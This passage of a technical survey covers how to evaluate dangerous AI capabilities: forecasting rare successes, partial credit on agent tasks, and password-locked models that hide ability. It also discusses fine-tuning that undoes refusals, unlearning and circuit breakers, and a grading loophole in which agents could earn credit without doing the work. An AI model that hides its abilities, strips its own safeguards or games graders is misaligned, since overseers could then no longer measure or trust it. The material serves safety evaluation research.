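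| Task and training data | Actual success rate at 2.4 billion | Predicted from one curve | Predicted from separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Dates, mixed | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji films, mixed | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best prediction, in the first row, was off by only 0.05% of the actual value. This was probably partly luck, because the same method missed by 1.7% to 19% in the other rows. The simpler method missed by 9% to 21%, which would still be accurate enough for most warnings. However, these are short extrapolations, because the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. Even on its best task, that model still failed about 94% of the time. The experiment shows that low success rates can grow predictably, but it cannot show how much warning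 time they provide before a model becomes capable, because none of the models became capable.

### Tasks that improve faster than the law predicts

The relation did not hold on some tasks. Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require following an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting a date with exclamation marks between its parts. On five of the eight, log(−log *p*) fell faster and faster as models grew, which they call accelerated emergence. A developer who fitted a straight line to the small models would have predicted too low a success rate for the large ones. On the other three tasks, one or both of the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

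Under this law, reasoning in several steps slows progress, so it does not explain the acceleration. If every step follows the law with its own exponent, the quickly improving steps dominate the early gains and the slowest step limits the later ones. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms, or "circuits", for the same task. If the model succeeds whenever its best mechanism does, progress can speed up when a mechanism that started out worse but improves faster becomes the best one. A formula with two mechanisms fitted the curves better than a straight line, but it also has more parameters to adjust, and the team acknowledges that it did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

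This is a serious problem for early warning, because data from before the second mechanism overtakes the first may contain no sign of it. It is safest to treat a forecast from tiny success rates as a lower estimate, and a developer would need to repeat the forecast for each new model size.

### Why the method needs a floor of zero

Hu and colleagues restrict PassUntil to tasks on which a guesser scores zero. On a four-option test, a model that guesses passes after about four attempts, and these lucky passes hide the small improvements the method is meant to detect. An evaluator would need about 12 billion independent questions to distinguish a success rate of 25.001% from one of 25% with 80% power. If guessing never succeeded, the same improvement of 1 in 100,000 would produce one success in every 100,000 attempts.

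Models can also pass open-ended tasks by luck. Some films in the emoji task have titles that are common words, such as "It", and the grading software accepted any answer that contained the title. Large and small models passed these questions about equally often, so the team removed nine of the 50 questions. Before treating one success in 100,000 as evidence of ability, an evaluator could run the same number of attempts on a negative control, or score the answers against a shuffled answer key.

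Checking so many answers is practical only if a computer can do it. Unit tests can grade 100,000 short programs, but an expert could not read 100,000 laboratory plans, so evaluators would need an automatic grader for biological tasks. Even if that grader wrongly accepted very few answers, those errors would hide a true success rate of 1 in 100,000.

### Many attempts and cut-off attempts

Two models that both average 1% on a single attempt can solve different shares of the questions when given repeated attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each question, 100 attempts at each will solve about 63% of them. If it always solves 1% of the questions and never solves the rest, 100 attempts will still solve only 1%.

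Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predict success over many attempts from a much smaller number. They assume that success rates vary between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. If *a* and *b* are its two parameters, the expected share of questions solved at least once in *k* attempts is

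1 − B(*a*, *b* + *k*)/B(*a*, *b*),

where B is the beta function. They also give harder questions more of the sampling budget, because a few attempts say little about a question the model rarely solves.

More attempts may not help if each one stops too early. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) separates wrong answers from unfinished ones, and applies the same beta model to answers limited to between 128 and 4,096 tokens. Agents on long tasks can need far more tokens. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that about 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cybersecurity tests were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. On one longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million.

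A cap on tokens can produce zeros on the tasks that matter most. In software engineering and cybersecurity, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so agents with a fixed budget run out on the longest tasks first. For one recent model, the length of cybersecurity task it could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. An evaluator who sees a zero should check whether the runs ended because the agent gave up or because it ran out of tokens, and extend some of them before estimating a success rate.

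### Forecasting rare answers to many prompts

Success rates also vary between prompts, and a developer who has tested only 1,000 prompts may need to predict how often the most effective of 100,000 will succeed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behavior being tested. Even a prompt that a model nearly always refuses can have an elicitation probability above zero.

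The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). If ψₙ is the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*, extreme value theory suggests a straight line,

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψₙ + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger values of *n*. Suppose the best prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of about one in a million, and the best in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts then multiplies −log *p* by two-thirds, so the method predicts probabilities of about 0.2% for the best of 10,000 and 1.7% for the best of 100,000.

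For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team then measured the probability that each prompt would elicit a fixed harmful answer, or a key word in it, from several Claude models. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

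The new method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while the baseline did so in 72%. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they can make a dangerous model look safe.

In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole answers, usually 100 for each of 10,000 prompts, and counted those containing the key word. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best prompt would succeed more than half the time. But a key word is a rough sign of useful instructions, since an incorrect answer can also contain it.

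In another experiment, the prompts assigned the model different jobs and personalities, and the model answered multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. The average error in the predicted probability of the worst choice was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test set has pushed that probability above one half. In those cases, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

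These forecasts cover more prompts to the same model, whereas Hu and colleagues forecast the success of a larger model. They are most useful for finding abilities hidden by refusal, because a correct harmful answer in one of 10,000 samples suggests that the model has the knowledge. They assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, but Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, which could make the real risk higher than forecast.

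### How the steps of a task combine

Repeated sampling becomes impractical when a task has many steps. If a model completes each of ten independent steps 30% of the time, it finishes the whole task about once in 170,000 attempts. Partial credit gives a usable score after far fewer runs, but that score can be hard to relate to the chance of finishing the task.

Suppose a model completes each of ten independent steps 80% of the time. Its average partial score is 80%, but its chance of completing the whole task is

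0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

Now suppose the model always fails one step and completes each of the other nine about 89% of the time. Its average partial score is again 80%, but it never completes the task. If it learned to do the other nine steps perfectly, its partial score would rise to 90% and its full success rate would stay at zero. An evaluator who sees only the 80% score cannot tell this model from the first one.

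The independence of the steps is also an assumption. If the model completes all ten steps in 80% of its runs and none in the rest, its average partial score and its rate of full success are both 80%. An average partial score of 80% is compatible with any rate of full success from zero to 80%.

The score also depends on whether later steps can earn credit after an earlier one fails. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, a failed step also fails any step that depends on it. If each of the ten steps depended on the one before, the first model's average partial score would fall from 80% to 36%, although its ability and its 11% chance of finishing would not change.

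### Multiplying success rates

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed using the steps to estimate the chance of full success directly. In their milestone method, the evaluator starts the agent at each step as if it had completed all the earlier ones, measures how often it completes that step, and multiplies the results:

*P*(task) = *P*(step 1) × *P*(step 2 | step 1) × … × *P*(step *n* | step *n* − 1).

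If a task has ten steps and a model has a 30% chance of completing each one, testing each step 100 times would give a rough estimate of its chance of completing the whole task. That would take 1,000 short runs, whereas seeing a single full success would take about 170,000 long ones.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this method on ten harmless tasks that the agents could sometimes complete. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and made 100 attempts at each milestone. When a run counted as successful only if the agent completed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval on seven, and the estimates were consistently too low.

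The estimates were too low because agents sometimes reached the right answer without following the prescribed steps. The team had chosen tasks with a natural order, which should have favored the method. It would probably underestimate success even more on tasks with many possible routes, such as fixing a large program.

The DeepMind researchers had a second method for agents that get stuck on a milestone. A human expert looks through several possible next actions, ranked by how probable the model finds them, and picks the first that seems to make progress. Choosing the action in position *i* multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), so even choosing the top-ranked action halves the estimate. If the expert accepts the model's first choice ten times in a row, the estimate is 1 in 1,024, although the model might have succeeded every time without help. Højmark and colleagues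 found that this method underestimated success on every task, so it would miss capabilities if used as an alarm. Its estimates also had little correlation with the true rates.

The milestone method is more useful for locating the hardest step. If a model usually succeeds at nine steps but fails at the other in all 100 attempts, an evaluator can apply PassUntil to that step alone, starting each attempt with the earlier steps completed. A later model's first successes on that step would be better evidence of progress than a higher average score. Evaluators need to choose the starting point carefully, because a human-written solution to the earlier steps may leave the work tidier than the model would.

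### Full and partial scores in practice

Cybersecurity competitions provide many tasks that divide naturally into steps. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a competitor finds and uses a weakness in a practice system to obtain a secret string. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 such challenges, each with a series of questions. The early questions ask about intermediate findings, and the last asks for the secret string. Agents answered one question at a time and could submit only one answer to each.

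The team recorded how often an agent solved a challenge without the questions, how often it answered the last question after seeing the earlier ones, and what share of all the questions it answered correctly. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the most questions correctly, 46.8%, but solved only 10% of the challenges without the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered slightly fewer questions correctly, 43.9%, but solved 17.5% of the challenges. With one attempt at each of 40 challenges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only three more than o1-preview.

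Partial scores are also much higher than full ones for more recent agents. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each, and the grading software examines the final state of the computer, so agents can do the steps in any order. The table compares four of the results, including two for the same model. In the "batched" setting, an agent can take several actions before looking at the screen again.

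| Agent | Tasks completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action at a time | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action at a time | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% |

The last three agents have almost the same partial score, but their completion rates range from 13.0% to 18.5%. On tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes, no model in the comparison fully succeeded, though partial scores stayed high. Giving agents more tokens mostly increased partial credit. Agents failed mainly because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task or didn't check the result, so being good at individual actions was not enough to complete the tasks.

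### What earns the credit

Some early steps are so generic that almost any competent agent can complete them. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints to measure progress on ten security challenges because no agent had fully solved a challenge in pilot runs. The best of ten models completed 35% of the checkpoints on average and the worst 5%. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 steps, often by surveying the system and collecting basic information, and then tended to get lost. They did better on challenges that followed a common pattern than on those that required an unusual discovery.

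A score of 35% could therefore mean that an agent is good at routine preparation that is also part of ordinary system administration. Reporting how often agents pass each checkpoint would show whether this is the case. Passing a checkpoint that a much weaker model also passes is little evidence that an agent can do the dangerous part of the task.

Guidance can also inflate partial scores. The questions in Cybench give an agent part of the plan by indicating what to look for next. GPT-4o solved a challenge with them that had taken the fastest human team 52 minutes, whereas no model working without them solved one that had taken more than 11 minutes. But only four of the eight models solved more challenges with the questions, while three solved fewer and one solved the same number. The questions also changed how many actions an agent could take, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of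 the plan.

Evaluators also have to choose a scoring rule. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of agents that collect and present information from the web, reports three partial scores alongside full success. Suppose a task has two checkpoints, one with a single requirement that the agent meets and one with nine requirements, of which it meets three. Its partial score could be 50% (the share of checkpoints completed), 67% (the average share of requirements met per checkpoint) or 40% (the share of all requirements met). *Bank-World* (2026) gives more weight to the most important parts of a task. On each of its single-turn banking tasks, the main decision and the actions it requires make up 50–60% of the score. As with corrections for answer length, an evaluator should choose the scoring rule before comparing models.

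### Mistakes by automatic graders

Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one language model summarise each run and another decide which checkpoints the agent had passed. They measured agreement with human graders by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of human graders averaged 0.78, and the best combination of summarising and judging models reached 0.72 with the humans. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement with the humans was worse than chance for all four judging models, probably because the summaries left out or distorted the evidence. A developer who changed the summarising model between two tests could mistake a difference in grading for a change in ability.

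Agents can also earn credit without doing the work. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes a task in which the agent must find the shortest walking route. If the grading software checked only the points along the way, it would accept a driving route. *OSWORLD 2.0* used generated tests and trial runs to look for such loopholes and for correct solutions that the software rejected.

Even accurate grading of individual requirements may not separate successful runs from failed ones. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, had one language model write a checklist for each task and a second model grade 4,455 runs from their logs. When one successful and one failed run were picked at random, the successful run had the higher partial score about 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. One failed run met all nine requirements on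 its checklist because a fault in the final file did not appear in the log.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Qin and colleagues paired a successful run with a failed run of the same task. In 58 of the 74 pairs that could be scored, both runs had the same partial score on the checklist. The checklist worked better on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The successful run scored higher in 40 of 69 pairs, lower in two and the same in 27.

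### Do partial scores predict later success?

A partial score is an early warning only if models with higher partial scores on a task they fail are more likely to succeed at it after more training or at a larger size. No published study seems to test this directly. Qin and colleagues compare partial scores with the outcome of the same run, which is a much easier test, and even there the relationship is weak on some tasks.

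Comparisons between models provide slightly more relevant evidence. In Cybench, the eight models' rankings by correct answers and by challenges solved without guidance have a correlation of about 0.83. But all eight models already solved some challenges, so the result does not show that partial scores can identify which of several failing models is closest to its first success. The models also differ in general ability, and greater ability would raise both scores even if progress on the early steps of a particular challenge were unrelated to success on the last one.

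A direct test would need a series of models and a set of tasks that the early models all fail. Evaluators would record which steps each model completed, then run later models on the same tasks with the same budget and grading. To count false alarms, they would also have to include tasks that no later model solved. Old runs could supply some of this evidence if evaluators saved the result of every step and not only the average.

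## Does fine-tuning uncover an ability or teach it?

Unlike prompting, sampling and partial credit, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, usually with far less data than pretraining used. To use it as a test, an evaluator splits a set of solved problems in two, trains a copy of the model on one part and tests the copy on the other. If training on a handful of examples raises the score well above chance, the model probably had most of the ability already.

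The same rise can have other causes, though. Suppose a model scores 26% on four-option virology questions, and 45% after training on 200 similar ones. It may have already known the answers and only started using them after training. It may have learned the format, or the training questions may have taught it some virology that helps with the test questions. Learning the format could mean learning to match options to letters, which lets the model show what it knows, or learning to pick the longest option, which raises its score even if it knows no virology. Picking the longest option could by itself explain a score of 45% on WMDP's biology questions.

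### Recovering an ability that researchers had hidden

Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by hiding the ability themselves. They trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they fine-tuned these "password-locked" models without the password. The score with the password measured how much hidden ability there was to recover.

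Three of the tasks needed long answers: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems and explaining mistakes in code. On these, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because full answers are more informative and harder to memorise. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits of information, whereas every line of a good program shows the model the standard to meet.

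Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, usually even when each area had its own password. Results on MMLU varied by subject. Training on an area that the researchers had never locked was not very effective, so an evaluator could miss a hidden ability if the training examples differ too much from it.

Poor demonstrations recovered less performance, however many the team used. Models trained on answers by Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often fell well short of their own performance with the password. On the code-explanation task, even the reference answers left a large gap, probably because the locked model could not imitate them well. Answers written by the strong version of the same model closed the gap. The need for suitable demonstrations is a problem for dangerous tasks, where an evaluator may have no expert solutions,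 or none in a style the model can follow.

When nobody can supply good answers but someone can check them, an evaluator can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct attempts. It recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanation. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so weak at mathematics that training had few correct solutions to reward. One of the methods used 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in total. A model with a success rate of one in 100,000 would have only about a 27% chance of producing at least one correct answer in that many attempts.

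Naturally hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these, because the researchers had trained the strong behavior into most of the models shortly before hiding it. In a separate experiment, they trained models with 18 million parameters to hide an ability from the start of training. Those models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned to hide it later, though the number was still small.

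### Giving every model the same practice

Outside such experiments, nobody knows beforehand how much ability a model that scores at chance has. Developers also prepare their models for standard tests to different degrees, for example by including multiple-choice questions in pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". It can make one model look more capable than another that knows just as much, even though it does not involve the test's own questions.

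Their remedy is to give every model the same practice before testing it. They fine-tuned each of 56 models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests before giving it MMLU. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples. Before this fine-tuning, models from after November 2023 scored an average of 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same pretraining compute. Afterwards, both gaps shrank to about half a point.

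The practice also changed the emergence curve. The team described accuracy *A* as flat at the chance level *r* until pretraining compute *C* reaches a take-off point *C*ₑ, then rising with the logarithm of compute:

*A* = *r* + α max(0, log *C* − log *C*ₑ).

They fitted this curve to the older models at several stages of fine-tuning. They also fitted a straight line with no flat section, to see how much of the variation in MMLU accuracy a steady rise would explain.

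| Practice examples | Take-off point on MMLU (FLOPs) | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, models scored above chance with about one twenty-third of the compute that the original models needed. A developer who tested only the original models would have seen scores no better than chance across that range. Changing the metric did not have the same effect, since MMLU performance still rose sharply when the team used the Brier score. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) develops the idea that the shift from fine-tuning might also help forecast larger models' abilities from small fine-tuned ones.

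On MMLU, the practice seems mainly to have taught the models how to answer multiple-choice questions. When the team switched MMLU to the cloze format, which does not require answering with a letter, newer models no longer had a significant lead. Newer and older models did equally well on cloze versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, but newer models led by 11 to 12 points when the team rewrote the questions with lettered options. Training all the models on the practice questions for MMLU removed most of that lead, although those questions came from other tests.

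The mathematics result is harder to interpret. The fine-tuning data for GSM8K contained about 200 million tokens, enough to teach some mathematics as well as the format. Because all the models were trained on the same data, equal scores afterwards would be consistent with fine-tuning either uncovering an ability or teaching it.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern with models fine-tuned for reasoning. These models beat their base models by an average of 27 points, but the gap almost vanished after a reinforcement learning method evened out the models' familiarity with the task. Models trained on a stronger model's outputs, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead, apparently because that training had taught them more than familiarity with the test.

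### Relearning filtered and unlearned knowledge

The difference between uncovering an ability and teaching it is easier to see in models whose developers have tried to keep out hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning has to teach a subject that developers filtered out of the training data, but it can bring back one that a later unlearning step only suppressed.

O'Brien and colleagues trained both kinds of model on papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, whereas several hundred steps usually undo unlearning. Those tokens amount to only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the models' original training. The team points out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, so collecting good training data may be the greater obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000,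 and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

A second experiment fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to hazardous biology. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when they relate to a hazardous topic, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on WMDP. Since the text could not have taught hazardous biology, the circuit-broken models must already have had the knowledge they recovered.

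The filtered models lacked some facts but could still use information they were given. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A chance-level score without the abstract is therefore weak evidence of what such a model could do with a search tool.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) measured how much training it takes to make up for filtering medical content out of the training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out either whole medical documents or individual medical tokens. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text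 until they predicted it as well as an unfiltered model did.

For comparison, they applied the unlearning method that Li and colleagues had introduced with WMDP to unfiltered models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as the unlearned model did, and the model with the strictest token filter needed 13 times as many. Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models, but its loss then fell steeply almost at once, while theirs fell gradually. A model's initial performance is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge remains.

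Larger models needed fine-tuning equal to a smaller share of their pretraining compute, and this share fell faster with size for unlearned models than for filtered ones. If a certain number of examples separated uncovering an ability from teaching it in a small model, an evaluator cannot use the same number for a large one.

### Testing on facts that the training cannot supply

The clearest way to rule out teaching is to test the model on questions that the training examples cannot help it answer. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) takes this approach, and one of its datasets consists of questions about when twentieth-century events happened. Learning when a treaty was signed does not help a model work out when an unrelated bridge opened. If training on some dates restores a model's accuracy on others, the other dates must already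 have been in its weights.

They define removal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If *Y* is the answer to a question and *U*(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, the information is gone when

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0.

In other words, someone who examined the weights would learn nothing about the answer. Nobody can directly compute how much information about the answer remains in a large model's weights, so the researchers estimate it from accuracy on the held-out facts. High accuracy shows that information remains, while accuracy near chance only suggests that little does, since a better method might still find some.

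Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and applied three unlearning methods to the full set of facts. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This percentage overstates recovery somewhat because it counts points earned by guessing. For example, if the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, an unlearned model with 88% of that accuracy would score 52.8%. Subtracting the 25% chance level from both scores gives a recovery of 79%, which is still most of the knowledge.

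The method also worked on a model built to hide individual facts. The researchers taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained the second half to suppress some of those birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other suppressed ones to 83%.

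But a failure to recover facts does not prove that they are gone. Each fact might be hidden in a different part of the model's network, so that restoring one does not restore the others. Independent facts are also hard to find. Many WMDP questions rely on the same information or on a general skill, so Deeb and Roger had to filter the test. For a skill such as programming, training on almost any good example helps somewhat with the others.

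Testing on a different subject can serve the same purpose. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a few samples from one hazardous subject in WMDP restored unlearned knowledge of another. For example, biology samples could restore knowledge of cybersecurity, which they are unlikely to have taught. Samples unrelated to the unlearned subjects did not restore it. O'Brien and colleagues did recover knowledge with unrelated text, but from models with a different safeguard. An evaluator should therefore try both kinds of data before concluding that a model lacks the knowledge.

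### Shuffled answers, comparison models and learning curves

When an evaluator cannot find independent facts, other controls can help narrow down the explanation. For example, the evaluator can adapt the random-label test for few-shot prompts by training another copy of the model on the same questions with the answers shuffled among them. Shuffling also breaks shortcuts such as picking the longest option. As with prompts, the result is clearest if the held-out score still rises.

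If accuracy stays at chance after fine-tuning on bad examples, the training may simply have taught the model to answer randomly. But bad examples can still uncover some ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on more answers from the weak model, correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

Retraining a model that never learned the subject shows how much the training itself can teach. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen their invented birthdays and retrained it on some of the birthday questions. Their standard procedure tries six learning rates, makes six passes through the data with each, and keeps the best score. The model's best score on the held-out questions was 31.2%. If the 36 scores were independent, the best would average about 30% from guessing alone. The training therefore taught the model little or nothing about the held-out birthdays.

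For a dangerous subject, a model trained on filtered data can play this role. Suppose the model under test rises from 26% to 48%, while a filtered model of the same size rises from 26% to 33% with the same examples. The filtered model's seven points include format, shortcuts and new learning. The remaining 15 points are better evidence of stored knowledge:

(48 − 26) − (33 − 26) = 15.

The two models should be alike in other respects. A model that already knows general biology will learn virology faster, so if only one model has that background, subtracting one model's gain from the other's would count some new learning as stored knowledge.

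Evaluators can also plot the score against the number of training examples and read the curve as they would for few-shot prompts. An early jump suggests that the model already had the ability, while a long climb suggests that fine-tuning taught it. Evaluators need to measure the score at short intervals and use enough examples, or they could miss the jump. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) retrained a model on a deceptive behavior that unlearning had suppressed. After ten examples, the behavior appeared in only 2% to 3% of held-out tests, so an evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the unlearning had worked. After 25 examples, it appeared in 88%.

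A steep curve can still mislead if the model was already damaged. One of the unlearning methods in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) damaged Zephyr-7B so badly that its general accuracy fell to 26%. Relearning raised its score on the targeted knowledge by 17 points, but also raised general accuracy to 55%. Because relearning had partly repaired the whole model, the 17-point gain did not show that the targeted knowledge in particular had been restored. Testing an unrelated subject before and after fine-tuning would expose this problem. In the same study, models that unlearning had barely changed gained almost nothing from relearning, as expected.

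### Misuse by prompting and misuse by retraining

How much these distinctions matter depends on what an attacker can do. If users can only send prompts to a model, the developer needs to know whether the model already has the ability. A large gain from fine-tuning on a few examples, measured on facts independent of those examples, is a warning because someone might find a prompt with the same effect. A gain that takes 300 million tokens of specialist text is much less relevant to misuse through prompts.

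The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people who download a model's weights can undo its safety training or optimise it for harmful uses. When a model's weights can be downloaded, an ability that fine-tuning teaches can therefore be as dangerous as one that it uncovers. The developer needs to estimate how capable the model could become, and how much data, computing power and expertise that would take. Experiments with password-locked models cannot provide this estimate, because they cover only abilities that a prompt could bring out.

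OpenAI attempted such an estimate before it released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. It trained copies of the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing dangerous requests and to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

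On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it passed the expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

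Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and giving the model a web browser, so much of the rise came from knowledge the model already had or could look up. In cybersecurity, where the original model never refused and browsing rarely helped, training made little difference. The score on professional-level competition problems kept out of training rose slightly, but the increase was within the margin of error. No model completed any simulated network exercise without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which more cybersecurity training did not fix.

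OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded from these tests that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level. OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open models much more dangerous, and found that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the same level as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could already do. They also warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little.

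The estimate for gpt-oss could be too low, because a better-equipped attacker might get further. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try training the model on the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of worst-case testing for open models, but says it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Because developers lack control over open models after release, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) asks them to act on lower capability scores for open models than for closed ones.

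## Can fine-tuning forecast when larger models will rise above chance?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU that fine-tuning lowers the scale at which models first beat chance, and that more training examples lower it further. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley used this shift to make forecasts. They considered a developer whose models all score at chance with a few-shot prompt, and who wants to know how much better the next model must be to beat chance.

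Their measure of progress is pretraining loss. In their tests, models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well, both before and after fine-tuning. They describe accuracy as flat until the loss *L* falls below a threshold *E*, and then rising in a straight line:

accuracy = *B* + *A* max(*E* − *L*, 0).

*B* is the chance level and *A* is the slope. If every model has a loss above the threshold *E*, their scores without fine-tuning show only that *E* is lower than the best model's loss. Fine-tuning raises the threshold above the loss of some existing models, so their scores become informative.

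### Fitting an emergence law

The evaluator takes several checkpoints from one pretraining run, fine-tunes copies of each on different numbers of examples *D*, and tests them all. Snell and colleagues found that the threshold follows a curve they call an emergence law:

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*.

To forecast the few-shot threshold, the researchers set *D* to the number of worked examples in the prompt. This treats a prompt with five examples like fine-tuning on five examples, which is a convenient but unproven assumption. Setting *D* to 1, or to twice the number of examples, made little difference to the forecasts.

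The invented numbers below use *k* = 0.006, α = 2 and *C* = 1.80, with natural logarithms.

| Examples (*D*) | Threshold *E*(*D*), in nats |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.09 |
| 200 | 1.97 |
| 5 (few-shot prompt) | 1.82 |

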